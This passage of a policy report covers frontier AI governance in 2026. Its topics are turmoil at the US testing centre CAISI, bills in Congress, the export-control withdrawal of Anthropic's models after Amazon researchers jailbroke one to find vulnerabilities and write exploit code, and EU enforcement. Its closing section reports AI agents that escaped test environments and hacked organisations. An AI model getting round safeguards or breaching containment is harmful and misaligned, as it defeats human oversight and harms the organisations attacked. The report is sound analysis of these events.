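Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman was named as Fall's successor (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). In November the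 centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

CAISI's relations with companies were better. In May it had new agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department removed the details from its website that month without explanation.

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. A Wall Street Journal headline on June 9 linked the move to growing national-security concerns. Under an executive order issued a week earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies were to test models' hacking abilities in a classified process, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results. A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on what a model can attack could help attackers. But the administration does not seem to have made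 that argument fully in public, and in August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd was mainly concerned with American competitiveness, but the halt also weakens oversight, because without published results outsiders cannot tell whether a company released a model despite a bad evaluation.

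The halt was partial. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16, after the instruction. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft methods for evaluating "uplift", roughly how much AI improves what a person can do. The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly to evaluations of American models, which American companies and agencies use most.

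In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

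Some Americans hope that proximity to the president will bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Burnham had also moved AISI to the centre of government that summer, but AISI moved as a unit, with a budget that was about to grow, whereas CAISI's staff began reporting informally to the White House while CAISI had no permanent director and could not publish freely.

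The administration's wider arrangements are also hard to check. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This is a very fast timetable, but no federal law requires the audits.

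### The case for a law, more money and a new home

CAISI exists at the Commerce Secretary's discretion, so a later secretary could close it. Transformer argues that writing its duties into statute would protect it from a hostile administration and help it attract staff by offering more job security. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies are about half as likely to be terminated supports the claim about protection. But in 2026 the White House left CAISI open while removing a director, restricting publication and changing whom the staff answered to. A statute would prevent such changes only if Congress wrote specific protections into it.

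More money would help sooner. The Institute for Progress points out that NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible, so the administration could give CAISI more without waiting for Congress. The institute blames a lack of preparation for the confusion that followed the release of Mythos. The White House had to assemble an interagency task force, officials summoned bank chiefs to an improvised meeting, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. A larger CAISI could have warned the government earlier, but it would not have stopped officials from ignoring its advice.

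Some members of Congress have also discussed moving CAISI out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a successful company that its product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national-security expertise and supercomputers, while the State Department and the Pentagon know more about diplomacy and military uses. However, Britain's experience suggests that a move could disrupt the staff's work for as long as two years, and CAISI may face urgent problems in that time.

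Other campaigners want more than a better testing centre. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

### What the bills would create

| Proposal | What it would create | Main powers | How soon |
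|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI in statute, with $100 million a year for 2027–29 | License outside auditors, receive incident reports, refer breaches to the Attorney General | CAISI within 60 days, audits within a year; CAISI's legal basis ends after three years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI in statute, with $20 million | No new powers over companies | Existing work would continue |
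| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models after outside evaluation, but set no binding safety standards | Once the regulator and evaluators are ready |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Approve or refuse advanced models before release | Once the regulator and evaluators are ready |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block models, limit how fast capabilities grow | Emergency halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

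Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first of these, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Its audits would cover companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Twice a year, an auditor licensed by CAISI would check whether each company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. A plan would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but breaking the law's transparency rules could cost them up to $1 million a day.

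The draft also addresses some of CAISI's recent problems. The director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI could pay experts as much as the vice president earns. No government could use information a company shared with CAISI to regulate the activity described in that information, which addresses the British worry that companies will show less to a body with power over them. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term, so another director could still go after four days. The three-year limit would make Congress revisit a fast-changing subject, but it would leave only about two years of audits before CAISI's authority expired.

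The draft stalled because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Lawmakers then tried to pass parts of it separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would keep CAISI as it is and order a study of whether it needs more powers or should be housed elsewhere. House budget rules stopped members from authorising more than $20 million. Obernolte and Trahan also produced the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

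The newest proposals go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside organisations for testing, while under the SAFE AI Act government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because an AI system could speed up research inside a company long before any release. The draft would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

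They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but see its timetable as the biggest problem. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. If the SAFE AI Act passed in July 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in January 2029. That would be at least a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers. The delay would hardly matter if AGI arrived around 2050, in line with the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates.

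The emergency halting orders would partly make up for the delay, because the Commerce Secretary could use them while institutions were still being built. But during those 18 months CAISI would probably have to tell the Secretary which models to halt, so its present budget is a weakness even in the strongest bill.

### The case against a stronger regulator

In 2025, Lutnick argued that government should help companies improve their voluntary practices and leave American innovation free of regulation. Compulsory approval takes time, and a Chinese competitor would not have to wait for it. The strength of this argument depends on how long the checks take and whether a dangerous release would set the industry back more than a delay would.

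David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, distrusts the companies that ask for rules. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law with outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, for example by enforcing rules that large firms can afford and new rivals cannot.

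Some evidence supports this suspicion. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The draft is a reason not to let companies write the law, but it doesn't show that every regulator would protect them. The Great American AI Act's revenue threshold would also spare start-ups the cost of audits. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a licensing system such as MONITOR's, because a new company might have to pay for evaluation before it could sell anything.

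CAISI's experience over the year is another reason for caution about licensing powers. If the White House can remove a director partly because of his former employer, officials with the power to license models could use it to punish companies they dislike. A court could guard against this. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). That would protect companies from vindictive officials, but it would also slow the government's response to a dangerous model, and the company might be the only one with the evidence the government needed.

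## The United States in June 2026: emergency controls on released models

No American law gives officials a general power to block a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale. It used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, and acted about a day after the first warning reached the White House. Officials had no agreed procedure for such a case, and people have argued since about whether the action created an undeclared licensing system for frontier AI.

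| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order asking developers for voluntary early access to their models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials about a way round Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
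| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |
| July 8 | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified process for testing hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the classified process, the NSA's director would also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who joined the framework could give the government access to a covered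 model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and could choose those partners together with officials.

Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. He could hardly have authorised either on his own. The law and policy journal Just Security pointed out that a president needs a statute to create a compulsory permit system, and that courts would quickly stop one without a plausible statutory basis.

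The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in the order. The order did not define "covered frontier model," provided no new funding, and allowed a major developer to decline to take part. It also covered only unreleased models, and ten days later officials faced one that was already public.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week into the agencies' 60 days. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

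Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the White House. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Officials sent Jassy to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could endanger the financial system. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according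 to The Decoder.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. Anthropic refused, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that gave it 90 minutes to comply. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American citizens could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

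### Why export law, and what it could not do

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Two features made them useful to officials who wanted to act quickly. First, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it had often done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Second, under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal framework plausible and noted that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

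Whether the letter was lawful depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The easiest answer is the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom it needed to fix the problem. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build, for example, equipment for cyber-attacks, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

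The remaining argument is that using a model remotely is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the rules considerably. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The government's best reply is that remote use permits distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule excludes the finished form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the risk of slow copying should make remote use an export when it does not bring finished programs under the rule. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access,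 which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The letter had other weak points. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. It also relied on a statute for controlling emerging technologies, and four members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the consultation that the statute requires. One customer challenge, Legion Legaltech v. United States, reached a federal court in Washington on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

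Officials had few alternatives. CAISI had no legal powers. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. And the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

Even if the courts had upheld it, an export order would have been a poor safety tool. It could not set a standard for safeguards; Commerce could only withhold permission until it was satisfied. Formally, the order left the models available to American criminals. An export order also cannot recall an open-weight model, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) explains.

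### Who decided, and on what evidence

Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took part in the decision, and Trump approved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). CAISI's testing seems to have had little influence on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", because officials had neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

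The government had a serious security case. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable is the same model, a jailbreak that removed all its safeguards would have given the public that ability. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Amodei would not fix the problem.

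Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up minor, known flaws. The US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic accepted that narrower jailbreaks existed, which fits the account in the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards. The company argued that if narrow jailbreaks justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

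Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the particular report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its staff gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Every model they tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in these results, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, not everything a determined attacker might have done with the same technique. Still, officials could have run the same comparison before they acted.

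There was also hostility between the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for lifting it, and whether the department had judged every company's models by the same standard. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether security or hostility weighed more in the decision.

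### Two weeks of talks

Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested it. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and did the same for Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

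Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also offered computing power for government testing, staff to work alongside the testers, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The new classifier inconveniences programmers by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

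Allied countries had to wait longer to regain access. The June 12 letter treated a British hospital's security team the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, because both were foreign persons. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing the models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. The organisations that regained Mythos on June 26 were American, and when the controls ended Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. At the G7 summit in mid-June, allied governments called for cooperation on safety standards.

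The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that the episode shocked Europe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats it as part of a wider shift towards making access to frontier AI a national-security matter. Other governments now have to plan for the possibility that a dispute in which they have no say will, within an evening, cut off access to a model their hospitals or cyber defenders rely on. AISI had tested both models before release, but that gave Britain no influence over whether it could keep using them.

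### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

OpenAI had spent a month showing GPT-5.6 to officials and was planning an open launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model to around 20 companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the participants with the government. OpenAI assessed the model as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but accepted it as the quickest route to a broad release. The government cleared the model 12 days later. The restriction was much less disruptive than the action against Anthropic because it came before launch, so no customer lost a tool already in use.

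Several writers concluded that the US government now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Adam Conner developed it in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in Lawfare in October. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government decided when GPT-5.6 could go on general sale and who could have it first, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused a request. The America First Policy Institute views the framework more favorably, as standardizing companies' existing practice of giving trusted defenders early access.

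A licensing system normally requires companies to get permission before selling, and it has published criteria, a named authority that decides, a penalty for selling without permission, and a way to appeal. Anthropic was literally under a licence requirement for 18 days, though the requirement came after its models had gone on sale. OpenAI in effect needed permission too, because it risked the same treatment as Anthropic if it went ahead without it. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the two companies in June and July. They carried much of the burden of a licensing system without its protections, and neither had published criteria to meet.

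It is less convincing as a description of a settled system. Both cases took place before the framework existed. The legal threat behind the framework is weak, and a company that sued might well defeat it. The framework also excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does nothing about the strongest Chinese ones. The framework would face its real test if an American developer declined to hand over a covered model and released it anyway.

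The administration had still not published its finished framework in September, when the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does stop them, AISI could lose the early access its work depends on. Outsiders had to rely on the text of the June order and press accounts.

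### What speed gained and what it cost

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, acting within a day could have prevented serious attacks. None of the bills before Congress could have given the government the power to act in time. The pressure also got Anthropic to fix the vulnerability quickly. But Fable had been public for three days before Friday's order, and the government could not undo any misuse that had already occurred.

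The missing procedure made the response much broader than the problem. Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos away from people who were using it to defend computer systems. With no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, the two sides argued by telephone for hours, then took more than two weeks to settle a question that a comparison with other models might have answered in a day or two. Anthropic started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale needs no legislation, and CAISI could have had one ready before June.

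A power to block releases does need legislation, and the two sides were closer on this than their quarrel suggested. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses its reasons and a court can review them. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted on Friday evening, but he would then have had to show his evidence.

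## The European Union: a regulator with dates fixed in law

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union (EU) has a regulator with statutory powers over frontier AI. This regulator, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act of 2024 set the dates when each set of duties would begin and when the Office could start enforcing them. The rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes every frontier model, have followed that schedule. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, six days before the first of them would have applied. The Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and had not opened a formal investigation by early December.

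### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission (2024) created the Office by its own decision in January 2024, while the Act was still in the last stages of adoption. The Office opened that June, so it had two years to recruit before it could enforce anything. It is part of the Commission's digital directorate and is funded through it, so it has no separate budget to compare with AISI's. Staff numbers give a better idea of its size.

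The AI Office's staff grew slowly. The Commission planned for more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About 60 already worked for the Commission, and it hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* In spring 2026 the Office still had "more than 125" staff. The total had passed 140 by the time Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, answered a question from a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

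On July 31 the Commission announced that it would add 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). Two months later the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, so the new staff had probably not arrived yet or had joined other parts of the Office. AISI already had more than twice that number of technical staff in 2025.

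Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's hiring problems to low pay, slow recruitment procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticises the Office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it began setting up. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano in about the same time. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks have since asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. That request suits the longer forecasts better than the shorter ones.

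The Office also has to promote the industry it regulates. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One deals with safety and another with regulation and compliance, while the other four encourage research and the use of AI in areas such as robotics and health. The Centre for Future Generations questioned giving one office both jobs because their aims often conflict, which is also the complaint about housing CAISI in the Commerce Department.

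### Who supervises what

The Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities supervise most of the products and services that companies build with them. For example, a Polish authority supervises a firm that sells CV-sorting software in Poland, but the Office supervises the developer of the underlying model. If one company makes both the model and the application, the Office can supervise both.

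The AI Board, where each member state has a seat, is supposed to keep national authorities consistent. The Act required every country to name its authorities by August 2025. At the Board's November meeting, governments were still sharing experience of appointing market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Some states are also building their own technical capacity, including Germany, which has a new institute.

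The Office can turn to a scientific panel for expertise it cannot hire. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts, at most three from any country, for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, is the chair. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. National authorities can ask for the panel's help through the Office. Its members took up their posts on June 1, 2026, two months before enforcement began, and first met in person in late November.

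### The calendar and its postponement

The Act became law on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over three years. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, changed some of the dates.

| Rules | Date set in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Began on time |
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Began on time |
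| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Began on time |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Began on time |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | Moved to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | August 2, 2027 | Moved to August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
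| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images | None | Added by the omnibus, from December 2, 2026 |

The new high-risk dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), and the two groups of bans come from the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The lack of technical standards was the most practical reason for the delay. For high-risk systems, the Act gives providers general duties, such as managing risks, using suitable data and allowing for human oversight. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these duties into specifications that engineers could test against, and a company that met the standards could presume that it was obeying the law. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Many governments also failed to name their supervisors on time, so in some countries companies would have had no supervisor to ask what the rules meant.

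Companies also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed the omnibus in November. A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

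There is a good case for postponing a duty that nobody can yet define precisely. Large companies can pay lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept, but a small firm might withdraw a useful product instead. A national authority that barely existed also could not have enforced the rules fairly.

But the delay means that people applying for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for protections the EU had promised by a fixed date. It also penalised companies that had paid to comply on time. Standards bodies and governments that missed one deadline may now expect the EU to move the next.

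Overall, the delay was defensible because the standards were missing, although the EU had known for years that it would need them. The EU did not postpone the rules for frontier models. Delaying those would have been much harder to justify, because they rest mainly on a code of practice that was already finished.

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. Companies now know when to be ready, but they may face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

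### What the Commission can do to a model provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

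These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to take the following steps:

1. It can demand documents and information, often after an informal dialogue with the company. It can also interview staff during an investigation.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including to source code.
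3. It can require the company to comply with the law or to reduce a serious risk. The company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or order the company to withdraw or recall it.
5. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

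The Commission does not have to go through all five. For example, it can fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access without proving that the model is dangerous. The Act's better-known maximum fine of 7% applies to banned practices, not to the model rules.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic lacked these protections in June. They also make it unlikely that the Commission could act within a day, because consulting the Board and evaluating a frontier model would probably take weeks. An order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU, although few developers would want to lose so large a market.

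### The first test: agents that left their test environments

The Commission gained these powers just after two companies disclosed serious failures. In July OpenAI reported the breach of Hugging Face, and on July 31 Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

The Commission sent its first demands for information that August. Leading developers had to explain their cybersecurity, safety and copyright practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts from a report by Euronews. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting about loss of control on October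 9, helped to write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes what the Office wanted to know:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any breach had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security

The Office had received a partial account through voluntary cooperation, and its new powers let it require a full one. Incomplete or misleading answers alone could lead to a fine.

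On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would face a difficult legal objection. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

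The Act's text gives the Commission some support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption would also be harder to invoke if a model involved in the incidents was already on sale in Europe. But a court could decide that the duty begins only when a developer puts the model on the market. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. This suggests that the company thought the Act might apply, though it might have reported the breach simply as a precaution.

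The answer matters beyond these two cases. AISI's November letter was about companies using AI to build their next models, and most of that work happens before any release. If the exemption covers that work, the EU's regulator would have the least power over the activity AISI considers most dangerous.

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, disagreed, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing subject, as Uuk reports. The Commission has been slow over the summer incidents partly because it must follow fair procedure. Although four months is not long for a first case under a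 new law, a frontier AI developer may release a more capable model before the Commission has finished asking about the last one.

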